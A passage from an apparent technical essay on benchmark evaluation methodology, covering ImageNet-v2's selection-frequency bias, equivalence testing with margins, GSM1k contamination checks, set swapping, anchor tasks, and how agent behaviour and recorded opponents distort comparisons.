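The best-documented case comes from ImageNet, an image-recognition dataset of photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes such as "goldfish" or "throne". After researchers had tuned their models on the same test images for years, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced a new test set, now known as ImageNet-v2, to see whether the models did as well on new images.

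They collected candidate photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site where the original images came from, choosing photographs uploaded during a similar period. They then showed grids of 48 images to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to select every image that contained a given class. At least ten workers judged each image. The researchers matched the new images to the originals by selection frequency, the share of workers who selected an image. They included some original ImageNet images in the grids to estimate the distribution they needed to match. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish images had selection frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images would come from that range.

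On average, workers selected the new images 73% of the time and the original ones 71% of the time, so the new images seemed slightly easier. Yet the models were 11.8 points less accurate on them. Recht and colleagues also built two sets from images with higher selection frequencies.

| How the researchers chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy from the original test |
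|---|---|---|
| To match the original distribution | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected each image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most frequently selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

Selection frequency predicts accuracy, so it was a reasonable statistic to match on. But the new images in the middle row were harder for the models than the originals, even though their selection frequency was 14 points higher. Regression to the mean could explain this. The new images were chosen using the same ratings that measured their selection frequency, so those ratings were too high on average. The new ratings played no part in choosing the original images, which had been in ImageNet for years.

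Recht and colleagues considered chance and overfitting as other causes. With 10,000 new images, chance could account for only about one point. If the models had overfitted the old test, the newest and most heavily tuned ones should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than older models. The researchers concluded that the new images were somewhat harder, probably because of small differences in how people had judged them.

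A gap this large would invalidate a comparison of two models tested on different sets. In the results that Engstrom and colleagues list, ResNet-152, an older model, scores 77.8% on the original images, and a version of the newer EfficientNet-B7 scores 75.1% on ImageNet-v2, so the older model seems to lead by 2.7 points. But when both are tested on the same images, EfficientNet-B7 leads by 7.7 points on the original set and by 8.7 on ImageNet-v2.

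### Measuring the images again

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each image in ImageNet-v2 and in a sample of the original test set. Workers selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the ImageNet-v2 images 80.7% of the time. ImageNet-v2 had previously appeared to be two points ahead, but was now about five points behind.

Both figures were higher than before, partly because the researchers screened the workers and put more images from the two test sets in each grid. If they had remeasured only the new images and compared the result with the original set's old figure of 71%, the new set would have looked almost ten points easier. Mixing both sets in the same grids avoided this because the workers couldn't tell which set an image came from.

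The researchers also checked whether the bias was present in the 2019 ratings, where changes in procedure could not explain it. They repeated the matching with five ratings per image and set the rest aside. The new set had an average selection frequency of 71% in the ratings used to choose it, the same as the original images, but only 69% in the ratings set aside. Using five ratings instead of ten also increased the drop in accuracy from 12 points to 14.

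In another test, they removed images from the candidate pool before matching if fewer than two of four other workers had selected them. The measured selection frequencies in the resulting set stayed within 0.2 points of those from the full pool, but accuracy rose by about three points. If the measurements had been exact, changing the pool should have made little difference. This is good evidence that the pool affected the difficulty of the matched images, as the model predicts.

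### From 11.7 points to 3.6

A lower selection frequency explains some of the drop in accuracy, but how much? To find out, Engstrom and colleagues estimated how the models would have scored on ImageNet-v2 if its true selection frequencies had matched the original's. Let A(s) be a model's accuracy on new images with true selection frequency s, and p₁(s) the distribution of s in the original test. The adjusted accuracy is

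∫ A(s)·p₁(s) ds,

which reweights the new images in the same way as Waymo's researchers reweight miles. The difficulty is that nobody observes s directly.

| Method | Remaining drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting with 5 of the new ratings per image | 8.5 points |
| Reweighting with 10 | 7.3 points |
| Reweighting with all 40 (the naive estimate) | 5.7 points |
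| Jackknife correction | 4.6 points |
| Parametric model | 3.6 points |

The naive estimate repeats the original mistake, with less noise, by treating the measured frequencies as true. The new images are therefore still slightly too hard. The remaining drop in accuracy keeps shrinking as the number of ratings grows, which suggests that 40 ratings are not enough to remove the bias.

The jackknife estimates bias from how much the estimate changes when one rating is left out. If the estimate with n ratings is wrong by c/n, then with one rating fewer it is wrong by c/(n−1). The difference is c/[n(n−1)], and multiplying it by n−1 gives c/n, the bias to subtract. Engstrom and colleagues left out each rating in turn and averaged the results. Here, the correction of 1.1 points comes from multiplying a change of about 0.03 points by 39, so the method needs very stable estimates. The bias also didn't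 follow c/n exactly, and its pattern suggests that the jackknife removed too little of it.

The parametric model describes the noise directly. It assumes that each worker selects an image with probability s, independently of the others, and finds the distribution of s that best explains all the ratings. The researchers used a mixture of three beta distributions for each test set. They fitted a smooth curve for A(s), allowing for the same noise, and combined it with p₁(s). This left a drop of 3.6 ± 1.5 points, so the difference in selection frequency accounts for about 70% of the original 11.7-point drop. The estimate changed little when they used fewer ratings or a distribution with over four times as many parameters.

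The assumption that workers judge independently is not quite right, because some tick more boxes than others regardless of what the images show. Engstrom and colleagues expect that accounting for this would explain more of the drop. They also point out that people may have applied a different standard when ImageNet was first built. The original images had met both that standard and the one used in 2019, while the new images had to meet only the 2019 standard. The 3.6 points include neither effect.

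The correction also weakens the evidence that later models gained more on the new images than on the old ones. Without the correction, each one-point difference between models on the original test corresponds to 1.13 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues had found a similar ratio and taken it as evidence against overfitting. With the correction, the ratio is 1.01 ± 0.09, so there is still no sign that later models gained less on the new images.

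### Other explanations for the drop

Later work offers other explanations, but none of it settles what caused the remaining 3.6 points. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), whose authors include the whole ImageNet-v2 team, tested five people on 1,000 images from each set. It counted an answer as correct if it named any class that was in the image. Each person's two scores were within one point of each other, while the models scored 5 to 8 points lower on the new images.

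This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that the new images have lower selection frequencies. The five people had co-written the paper and trained for the task, and they could consult 100 example images for every class, so they may have recognised unclear images that an ordinary worker would have skipped. Sets that are equally hard for trained people can still differ in difficulty for models, so the result doesn't show that the sets were well matched for models.

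Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attribute much of the drop to images that show several objects. A photograph labelled "desk" may also contain a laptop and a mug, but the usual scoring counts "laptop" as wrong. Under that scoring, 315 models lost between 6 and 14 points on the new set. When any valid label counted as correct, they lost between 0 and 11. With a measure that gives equal weight to images with one, two, three or more valid labels, they lost at most 6.

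However, the two sets of labels come from different projects. In the labels Anzaku and colleagues used, about 48% of the new images have more than one valid label, compared with 16% of the original ones. They also cite estimates of 34.4% and 30.0% by Shankar and colleagues, who labelled images from both sets themselves. Some of the apparent difference may therefore come from more generous labelling of the new set, which would also make its images easier to get right. This could explain why Anzaku and colleagues found models with almost no drop and Shankar and colleagues did not.

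The explanations based on images with several objects and on errors in selection frequency may also overlap. Workers could easily overlook a small object in a crowded scene, which would lower its selection frequency, and a model might name a different object there.

### Preventing and correcting the error

The simplest remedy is to measure the chosen tasks again and use only the new results to judge the match. Combining the old results with the new ones brings back part of the error. In the beta example with 10 raters, the chosen items have a measured mean of 60%, and 10 new raters would give about 57.1%. Averaging all 20 ratings gives 58.6%, which is still too high. The evaluator should also remeasure both sets together, as Engstrom and colleagues did. If ratings are expensive, the evaluator can instead set aside some of the existing ones before choosing the tasks, though this leaves fewer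 ratings to choose with.

Fresh measurements reveal a mismatch but don't remove it. If the evaluator uses them to drop the tasks that now look too hard, the remaining tasks will again include some that look easier than they are by chance. The error will usually be smaller the second time, but checking it requires another round of measurements.

Using more raters per task reduces the error in the initial measurement. In the beta example, the shortfall with n raters is 40/(n+4) points, so keeping it below half a point requires at least 77 raters for every candidate task, including those the evaluator later rejects. This may be affordable when the reference agents are cheap language models, but it rarely is when they are people.

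Modelling the noise can balance the sets better with the same ratings. Before matching, the evaluator moves each task's measured rate towards the average of the pool it came from. If k of n people solve a task, and solve rates in its pool follow Beta(α, β), the adjusted rate is (k+α)/(n+α+β). For a task that eight of ten people solve, the adjusted rate is 10/14, or 71.4%, if the task comes from a candidate pool with α = β = 2, and 11/15, or 73.3%, if it comes from a target set with α = 3 and β = 2. A candidate would therefore need a measured rate of about 83% to match a target task measured at 80%.

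If the model is right, matching on the adjusted rates makes the true averages agree, but the true rates may still be more spread out in one set than in the other. The evaluator can estimate α and β from the ratings of the whole pool, and so needs to keep the ratings of rejected tasks. If the sets are already fixed, the evaluator can instead use a noise model to reweight the scores, as Engstrom and colleagues did.

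Randomly dividing a single pool avoids the bias without a model. Suppose two tasks both have a measured solve rate of 80%, and a coin flip decides which agent gets which. One of them may really be a 60% task that happened to be tried by ten good solvers, but it is equally likely to go to either agent. The same is true of every task whose measured solve rate is too high or too low, so the two sets have equal true difficulty on average. Noisy measurements still make any single division more likely to be uneven, because tasks grouped by measured solve rate can differ in true difficulty.

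The evaluator can filter the pool before splitting it at random, for example by removing every task that fewer than two people solved. The remaining tasks will be harder than their measured difficulty suggests, but equally so in both sets. Recht and colleagues note that they could have tested models on equivalent data if ImageNet's creators had collected more images, split them at random and kept one half hidden for several years, but they knew of no such hidden set.

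Adding new tasks to only one set, as ARC-AGI-2's designers tended to do with its private sets, brings back the risk of imbalance. The sets then come partly from different pools, so tasks with the same measured solve rate may have different true rates. If the old tasks followed the target distribution in the beta example and the new ones followed the pool's distribution, matching on solve rates measured with five people per task would leave the new set 4.4 points harder. There would be no bias if old and new tasks had the same distribution of difficulty, but the evaluator can't assume they do just because the chosen tasks match.

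If the old tasks are still secret, the evaluator can avoid the problem by dividing the old and new tasks separately, so that each set gets a random half of each group. Public tasks can't go into a private set, so if the old tasks are public, the evaluator has to rely on fresh measurements or a model of the noise.

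## Testing whether the sets are equivalent and correcting what remains

New measurements of two matched sets will almost never agree exactly, so the evaluator has to decide whether they are close enough. Suppose a reference agent solves 50 of 100 tasks in set 1 and 44 of 100 in set 2. Sets of equal difficulty would produce a gap of six points or more about 40% of the time. The gap isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the sets are equivalent.

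But the same results are compatible with a large difference, since the 95% interval for the gap runs from −8 to +20 points. With only ten tasks per set, the agent could solve seven in one and four in the other, and that gap wouldn't be significant either. If a non-significant result counted as proof of equivalence, testing fewer tasks would make equivalence easier to prove.

### Two one-sided tests

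An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis. The evaluator assumes that the sets differ by a meaningful amount and checks whether the data rule this out, usually with a pair of one-sided tests.

1. Before seeing the results, choose a margin m, the largest difference that would be acceptable.
2. Test at the 5% level whether the data rule out a difference of −m or lower.
3. Test at the 5% level whether the data rule out a difference of +m or higher.
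4. Call the sets equivalent only if both tests succeed.

This is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval for the difference to lie between −m and +m. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) gives the rule in both forms. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the true difference can't be both below −m and above +m, so only one of the two tests can go wrong and the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence stays at 5%.

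In the example, the 90% interval runs from −5.6 to +17.6 points, so the sets fail the equivalence test at margins of both 5 and 10 points. The evaluator has shown neither that the sets differ nor that they are equivalent, and needs more data.

Two sets can also differ significantly and still be equivalent within the margin. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) generated logic puzzles in English and Korean from the same settings and chose a margin of ±10 points in advance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 49.5% of 2,400 English puzzles and 44.5% of 2,400 Korean ones. If the puzzles are independent, the 90% interval for the gap is about 2.6 to 7.4 points. The English puzzles were easier for this model, but by less than the margin.

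### Setting the margin

The right margin for matched sets depends on the comparison being made. If the sets differ by up to m points for agent B, and agent A leads by g points, then A's true lead on its own set is between g − m and g + m, before allowing for chance. A 5-point margin is narrow enough to interpret a 12-point lead but not a 4-point one. Choi and colleagues' margin of 10 points would be too wide for most comparisons between agents.

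The choice of margin can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of language-model designs by their prediction error. Five pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten were equivalent at a margin of 0.03. A researcher who picked the margin after seeing these results could report either one.

Researchers justify their margins in different ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and less than the usual disagreement between raters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because the groups of models it distinguishes are 30 to 48 points apart. Both papers also report results for wider margins, and the second adds a stricter margin of 3 points.

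An equivalence margin is too wide if it includes the effect that the test is meant to rule out. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) used 5 points as both the threshold for an effect of interest and the equivalence margin. The paper acknowledges that its finding of equivalence is therefore compatible with an effect of that size.

Many claims of equivalence come with no margin. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that a language model performed as well after compression as before. None had a numerical margin stated in advance.

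### How many tasks the test needs

Suppose the reference agent solves about half of the tasks and each set has n of them. The standard error of the difference between its two scores is √(0.5/n), so the 90% interval extends 1.645 × √(0.5/n) to either side of the observed difference. Even if that difference is exactly zero, the interval fits inside the margin only if

n ≥ 0.5 × (1.645/m)².

For a margin of 5 points, this is 542 tasks per set. With fewer, the sets can't pass whatever the results are.

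With 542 tasks, however, the sets would pass only if the observed difference were almost exactly zero, which is unlikely even for equally difficult sets. For such sets, the observed difference falls within 1.28 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, the evaluator therefore needs

n ≈ 0.5 × ((1.645 + 1.28)/m)²,

or about 1,700 tasks per set for a 5-point margin.

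| Margin | Fewest tasks per set that could pass | Tasks per set for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 136 | 430 |
| 5 points | 542 | 1,700 |
| 3 points | 1,504 | 4,800 |
| 2 points | 3,382 | 10,700 |

The last column assumes that the sets are equally difficult. If one is 2 points harder, an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test at a margin of 5 points requires about 3,400 tasks per set. Many agent benchmarks are far too small for this. ARC-AGI-2's public and semi-private sets have 120 tasks each, so for an agent that solves about 50% of tasks, they couldn't pass even at a margin of 10 points.

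It takes far fewer tasks to show that two models are equivalent when both attempt the same ones. Singh calculates that comparing a compressed model with its original typically needs 1,855 shared tasks for a margin of 2 points, compared with 7,722 if the analysis treats the two runs as independent. However, Singh's formula uses 0.84 where the one above uses 1.28, so these task counts give about a 60% chance of passing when there is no true difference, not the stated 80%. Reaching 80% takes about 1.4 times as many tasks in both cases.

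An evaluator checking matched sets can't reduce the number of tasks this way, because one agent is running different tasks. Matching the tasks one to one helps only a little. At the correlation of 0.16 calculated earlier for tasks matched as easy or hard, it reduces the number needed from 1,700 to about 1,400.

These calculations treat each set as a sample from many similar tasks. Repeated runs can show almost exactly how much two particular sets differ for the reference agent, even if the sets are small. But part of that difference depends on how this agent does on those tasks, and it may not be the same for agents A and B. The reference agent should therefore resemble A and B. It also shouldn't have been used to choose the tasks, which is why Lenton and colleagues checked their private ARC puzzles on two models they hadn't used in the selection.

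### Building and checking GSM1k

GSM1k, a set of new arithmetic problems written to match the public GSM8k test, illustrates how much an audit can and can't establish. Zhang and colleagues showed each writer three GSM8k problems with the same number of solution steps and asked for a new problem with that number. Reviewers checked the 2,108 drafts, and other people then solved them without seeing the intended answers. The researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed.

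These two stages left 1,419 problems, and a quality audit reduced that to 1,375. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8k's, so the researchers removed another 170 to bring the distributions closer, which left 1,205. Discarding problems on which two people disagreed removes mistakes but may also remove some hard problems that people get wrong.

Zhang and colleagues then made three checks. None used an equivalence margin, but the published figures show roughly how large a difference each check could have missed.

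One was the odd-one-out test described earlier, in which 19 participants found the one new problem among five 21.83% of the time (95% interval 19.5% to 24.2%), against 20% for guessing. If people recognised a share q of the new problems and guessed on the rest, their success rate would be q + (1 − q)/5. A rate of 24.2% corresponds to q = 5%, so at most about one new problem in 20 was recognisable. This result is precise, but the test covers only how the problems look.

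In another check, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, with standard deviations of 0.93 and 1.11. If the two averages are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.5 fewer GSM1k problems to 1.1 more, so people could be as much as 12% slower or 27% faster on GSM1k. The features of a problem that affect a person's speed might also differ from those that affect a model's accuracy without a time limit.

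The remaining check used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8k. The largest version of GPT-2 scored 0.9% on GSM8k and 0.7% on GSM1k. These scores would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points, but GPT-2 would pass however hard the GSM1k problems were, because its score could fall by at most 0.9 points.

With scores this low, a large difference in difficulty between the sets could go undetected. GPT-2 solved about 12 problems in one set and 8 in the other. Under the Rasch model, allowing for chance, these counts are compatible with a difference that would take about 25 points off an agent scoring near 50%.

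Pythia-12B, another weak model in the paper, was trained on the Pile, a text collection that predates GSM8k. It scored 3.6% on GSM8k and 2.5% on GSM1k with the standard prompt, and 4.9% and 3.0% with another prompt. The second gap is larger than chance would usually produce, although it is one result among more than 60 models. It suggests that the new problems may be somewhat harder for weak models even without contamination.

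### The drop in scores and its rival explanations

Zhang and colleagues ran their tests between April and July 2024. Some models scored much lower on the new problems, while the leading models at the time scored about the same on both sets.

| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 |
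| Llama 2 70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |

Some of the smaller drops are weaker evidence than they appear. The paper labels its p-values as two-tailed, but they match one-tailed tests. For example, the p-value for Yi-34B-Chat's 3.5-point drop is listed as 0.030 but should be 0.060.

One explanation for the drops is that GSM1k is harder. The leading models' results are poor evidence against this because those models solved nearly every problem. Claude 3 Opus appeared to do better on GSM1k only because some of its answers were in the wrong format for the program that extracted them. When people extracted the answers instead, it scored 95.5% on GSM8k and 95.2% on GSM1k. Under the Rasch model, a difference in difficulty large enough to explain Yi-6B-Chat's entire 8-point drop would lower a score of 95.5% by only 1.7 points,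 which is about the size of the margin of error.

Models in the middle of the range are more informative. The same difference in difficulty would have lowered Llama 2 70B from 55.2% to about 47%, but it scored 54.4%. The 90% interval for its drop is −2.5 to +4.1 points, so for this model the two sets pass an equivalence test at a margin of 5 points. A general difference in difficulty therefore can't explain the largest drops, though a difference that affects only some kinds of model still could.

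Another explanation is that the models had memorised GSM8k problems. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it saw in training. Models that assigned higher probabilities to GSM8k problems tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. But Math-Shepherd assigned the problems a relatively low probability and still had one of the largest drops, and the Llemma models, which are known to have trained on a few GSM8k problems, had almost no drop.

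Developers can also overfit to a test without training on its problems, either by training on similar ones or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Math-Shepherd may have learned about GSM8k's solutions indirectly, through a second model that graded its reasoning. They also think the strongest models may be able to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. In the Mistral family, only the largest model showed no drop on new problems, and the company is unlikely to have protected only that model from contamination.

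The size of the drop also depends on the prompt. The standard prompt contained five solved problems from GSM8k's training set, while the alternative used other examples and a different answer format. With the standard prompt, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 3 points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8k (21.7% against 18.7%). With the alternative, it scored 6.4 points lower on GSM1k (69.6% against 76.0%). Most of its answers under the standard prompt presumably failed for reasons unrelated to arithmetic, which would hide any real difference between the sets.

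Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, points out that a drop in score could come from memorisation, a difference that the matching missed, or a model's adaptation to the style of GSM8k. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right for a particular model.

### The classifier test

The classifier test can reveal some differences that matching missed, without running either agent. The evaluator trains a program on tasks labelled by set, then uses it to predict which set other tasks came from. If GSM1k mentioned prices more often than GSM8k, for example, the program could use that difference to predict better than chance. Zhang and colleagues' odd-one-out test applied the same idea with people as the judges, but a program can also detect small statistical differences that people would overlook.

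The usual measure of success is balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of set 1 tasks assigned to set 1 + share of set 2 tasks assigned to set 2).

Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Ordinary accuracy can mislead when the sets differ in size. With 900 old tasks and 100 new ones, a program that always answers "old" is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is ½ × (100% + 0%) = 0.5.

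Balanced accuracy is connected to the equivalence assumption, because an agent's own results can serve as a classifier. Suppose an agent passes a share p₁ of set 1 and p₂ of set 2, and the evaluator guesses "set 1" whenever it passes a task. The balanced accuracy of these guesses is

½ × (p₁ + 1 − p₂) = 0.5 + (p₁ − p₂)/2.

If the agent scores 6 points higher on set 1, the result is 0.53. So if no possible classifier could exceed 0.52, no agent's expected scores on the two sets could differ by more than 4 points.

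A real classifier gives no such guarantee, because a better one might exist. Braun's classifier uses the words in a text, short sequences of characters, simple counts such as length and digits, and how predictable the text is to a separate language model. It may not detect that one problem needs two steps and another needs five. Balanced accuracy also varies by chance. With 500 tasks per set, its margin of error is about ±0.03, which corresponds to 6 points in an agent's score.

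Braun designed the test as part of a method that uses a model's internal activations to detect contamination. Before looking for signs of memorisation, the method checks whether the suspected texts differ from the comparison texts in ways unrelated to the model. Braun ran this check on three kinds of data.

| Texts compared | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| WikiMIA: Wikipedia texts from before and after a cut-off date | 0.855 to 0.856 |
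| The Pile: training and validation texts from GitHub and Wikipedia | 0.490 to 0.521 |
| PIQA: questions from one test, divided at random | 0.508 to 0.515 |

The PIQA results are a useful control because a random split should leave no differences for the program to detect. The WikiMIA texts were easy to tell apart, so Braun drew no conclusion about contamination from them.

For GSM8k and GSM1k, Braun proposes the test but reports no result. The paper calls it "a check that costs nothing" and includes it in the plan for later work.

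Even if the program did separate the two sets, they might still be equally difficult, because the difference could be harmless, such as the names of the people in the problems. The evaluator should find out which features the program relied on and check whether they predict reference agents' scores. If they do, the evaluator can match the sets on those features too or reweight the tasks.

### Swapping the sets

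If both agents can run both sets, the evaluator can cancel out a difference in difficulty between the sets without measuring it. Suppose set 2 is 6 points harder than set 1 and agent A is truly 3 points better than agent B.

| Round | A's set | B's set | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 3 + 6 = 9 points |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 3 − 6 = −3 points |

The mean of 9 and −3 is 3, which is A's true lead. Half the difference between the two numbers is 6, which is how much harder set 2 is. Robotics researchers could do the same with two test benches by moving each robot policy to the other bench halfway through.

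The difference in difficulty doesn't have to be the same for both agents. In the notation used earlier, where m(A,S₁) is A's expected score on set 1, the mean of the two leads is

½ × [m(A,S₁) − m(B,S₂) + m(A,S₂) − m(B,S₁)],

which is the average of A's lead on set 1 and its lead on set 2. If set 2 is 6 points harder for B but only 2 points harder for A, the mean is still correct for the two sets combined. A's lead is then 4 points larger on set 2, so the evaluator should report both leads as well as the mean.

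After the swap, both agents have run every task, so the evaluator can analyse the scores task by task as an ordinary paired comparison. This is more precise than treating the two rounds as separate experiments.

Swapping assumes that neither agent gains more than the other between rounds. If both score 4 points higher in the second round, the leads are still 9 and −3. But if only A improves by 4 points, the leads are 9 and 1, and their mean is 5 instead of 3. An uneven gain can come from carry-over from the first set, an update to one of the models, or a leak of the tasks between rounds.

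### Anchor tasks

Swapping is impossible if an old agent is no longer available or if the tasks it ran have since become public. The evaluator may still be able to link the sets through tasks that agents on both sides have run, called anchor tasks. Exam boards use the same method to compare candidates who took different versions of an exam.

Suppose older agents ran set 1, newer agents ran set 2, and both groups ran the same anchor tasks.

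| Group | Own set | Anchor tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Older agents | 60% on set 1 | 55% |
| Newer agents | 62% on set 2 | 65% |

The newer agents lead by 10 points on the anchor tasks but by only 2 points when each group is scored on its own set. If the sets were equally difficult, the lead would be 10 points in both cases, so set 2 appears to be 8 points harder. Agent A, from the older group, scored 62% on set 1, and agent B, from the newer group, scored 57% on set 2. Adding 8 points to B's score gives 65%, which puts B 3 points ahead of A instead of 5 points behind.

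This correction works only if leaks haven't made the anchor tasks easier for the newer agents. Suppose the newer agents had trained on some of these tasks, and 4 of their 10 points came from that training. Set 2 would then be only 4 points harder, B's corrected score would be 61%, and A would be ahead by 1 point. Anchor tasks are especially likely to leak because the evaluator has to reuse them, so they should be kept secret. The harness rules, time limits and scoring also have to stay the same.

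The method also assumes that the two groups would differ by as much on either set as they do on the anchor tasks, so the anchors should contain the same mix of task types and difficulties as the sets. If the anchors are so easy that both groups solve nearly all of them, the evaluator will underestimate both the newer agents' lead and the difficulty of set 2. Adding a constant number of points is also only an approximation for agents whose scores are far from their group's average. An evaluator can improve on it by fitting a Rasch model to all the results.

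With only two agents, anchor tasks add nothing to a direct comparison. If A leads by 5 points on the separate sets and trails by 3 on the anchors, the correction treats the 8-point difference as an effect of the sets and subtracts it, which leaves the 3-point deficit on the anchors. The evaluator could have reported that deficit directly as a paired comparison. It would be imprecise, because with 40 anchors and a correlation of 0.6 between the agents' scores, its standard error is about 7 points for agents near 50%. Using groups of agents reduces the part of this error that comes from individual agents' luck, but not the part that comes from having only 40 tasks.

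## Agents that change the episode or learn between episodes

Agents help shape their episodes, even when they aren't trying to exploit the test, but the methods described so far assume that the evaluator fixes each episode before the agent starts. An agent that asks unnecessary questions makes a conversation longer, and an agent's notes may make its tenth task easier than its first. As a result, sets of episodes that matched at the start can become unequal.

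### Matching on the number of turns

The number of turns in a conversation, like the number of moves in a maze, depends partly on the agent. Suppose two agents handle equal numbers of easy and hard customer requests. The table shows how often each agent succeeds and how many turns it takes, counting each message to the customer as one turn.

| Agent | Easy requests | Hard requests | Success on all requests |
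|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 turns, 95% success | 6 turns, 70% success | 82.5% |
| Weak | 6 turns, 80% success | 9 turns, 40% success | 60% |

Comparing the agents only on conversations of the same length can make the weak agent look better. An evaluator might do this on the assumption that long conversations come from hard requests. In six-turn conversations, the weak agent leads by 80% to 70%, even though it is worse at both easy and hard requests. It leads because all its six-turn conversations are about easy requests, while all the strong agent's are about hard ones. Matching on length created this imbalance.

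More data would make the estimate more precise without removing its bias. A regression that adjusts for the number of turns has the same problem, as does matching on tool calls, cost or running time.

The user also affects the number of turns. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) had one GPT-5.5 agent serve seven simulated customers, each played by a different language model. The choice of customer changed the agent's average number of turns by 26%.

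An evaluator can still match episodes on the number of turns a reference agent takes, because that number is the same whichever tested agent receives the request. It is also useful to report each tested agent's average number of turns beside its success rate. The strong agent averages 4.5 turns and the weak one 7.5. The evaluator can also set a turn limit in advance. With a limit of six, the strong agent would still score 82.5%, while the weak one would run out of turns on every hard request and score 40%.

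### Dropping episodes that an agent did not finish

Leaving out crashed or unfinished episodes also selects episodes by something the agent did. *EvoX* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares six harnesses, including the paper's own, also called EvoX. Each harness ran six language models on tasks from five benchmarks. The paper's table covers the 691 task-model combinations for which all six harnesses had a valid result.

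| Harness | Runs that ended normally | Success among those runs | Success among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 73.4% | 73.6% | 56.2% |
| Hermes | 74.0% | 70.6% | 54.4% |
| Prime Agent | 69.8% | 68.5% | 50.4% |
| Claude Code | 73.1% | 68.1% | 55.3% |
| Codex | 69.9% | 68.1% | 49.6% |
| Pi | 79.9% | 66.1% | 55.9% |

EvoX leads Pi by 7.5 points among runs that ended normally, but by only 0.3 points, or two successes out of 691, among all runs. Pi ranks second of the six harnesses on all runs and last on those that ended normally.

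The EvoX harness ended 117 runs with an error code, while Pi ended only 5 that way and more often ran until it finished or timed out. Leaving out every run that didn't end normally removes 169 of EvoX's failures but only 118 of Pi's. The researchers present EvoX's 73.6% success rate on the remaining runs as a sign that its results don't simply come from finishing more often. But a harness can also raise this rate by aborting runs it would have failed.

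For their main comparison, they followed a better rule. A run counted as a failure if the agent caused the failure or produced a correct result after the time limit. They excluded runs that failed because of the testing equipment, and could set a run aside for review when the evidence conflicted. They then compared the harnesses only on the combinations that were valid for all six, so if one harness lost a run, the same task was removed from the others.

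Under this rule, someone has to decide what caused each failure, which isn't always clear. If a program runs out of memory, the machine may have had too little, or the agent may have used more than it needed. The evaluator should write the criteria in advance and apply them without knowing which agent was running. Equipment faults can also depend on the agent, because an agent that runs longer or sends more requests is more likely to encounter an outage.

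Excluding runs can affect the result even when the exclusion rule is fair. The plan was for 132 tasks and six models, or 792 combinations, but 101 are missing from the comparison. If Pi had solved two more of those than EvoX, the harnesses would have tied. Rerunning the affected episodes would avoid this problem, provided that the evaluator applies the same rerun policy to every agent.

### Recorded and live opponents

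Replaying a recorded opponent seems to give two agents identical episodes. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Suppose the evaluator has a recording of an opponent that cooperated in all 100 rounds of a match. The opponent was playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. It always cooperated because the other player did. The evaluator now tests one agent that always defects and another that always cooperates.

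| Agent | Points against the recording | Points against live tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 500 | 104 |
| Always cooperates | 300 | 300 |

The recorded opponent cooperates whatever the agent does, so the defector gets 5 points in every round. The live opponent cooperates once and then retaliates, which leaves the defector with 5 + 99 × 1 = 104 points. The defector beats the other agent by 200 points when both play the recording, but loses to it by 196 when both play the live opponent.

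Both agents faced the same recorded moves, but those moves were replies to a cooperator, so they are a fair test only for an agent that would have prompted the same replies. Recordings suit the parts of an environment that don't react to the agent, such as the weather. When part of the environment does react, the evaluator should give both agents the same opponent, starting in the same state, and let it respond. The two episodes may then contain very different moves, even with a shared seed.

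### Ordinary regret and policy regret

Researchers who study learning in repeated games had the same problem when measuring a player's performance. They usually measure regret, the difference between the player's result and that of some alternative. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue that the standard definition loses much of its meaning when the opponent reacts to the player, and propose policy regret instead.

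They define both in terms of losses. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, restate the definitions in terms of payoffs, which fits the example better. Let aₜ be the player's move in round t and let uₜ(a₁,…,aₜ) be the payoff in that round, which can depend on every move so far. If the alternatives are to play one move a throughout, then

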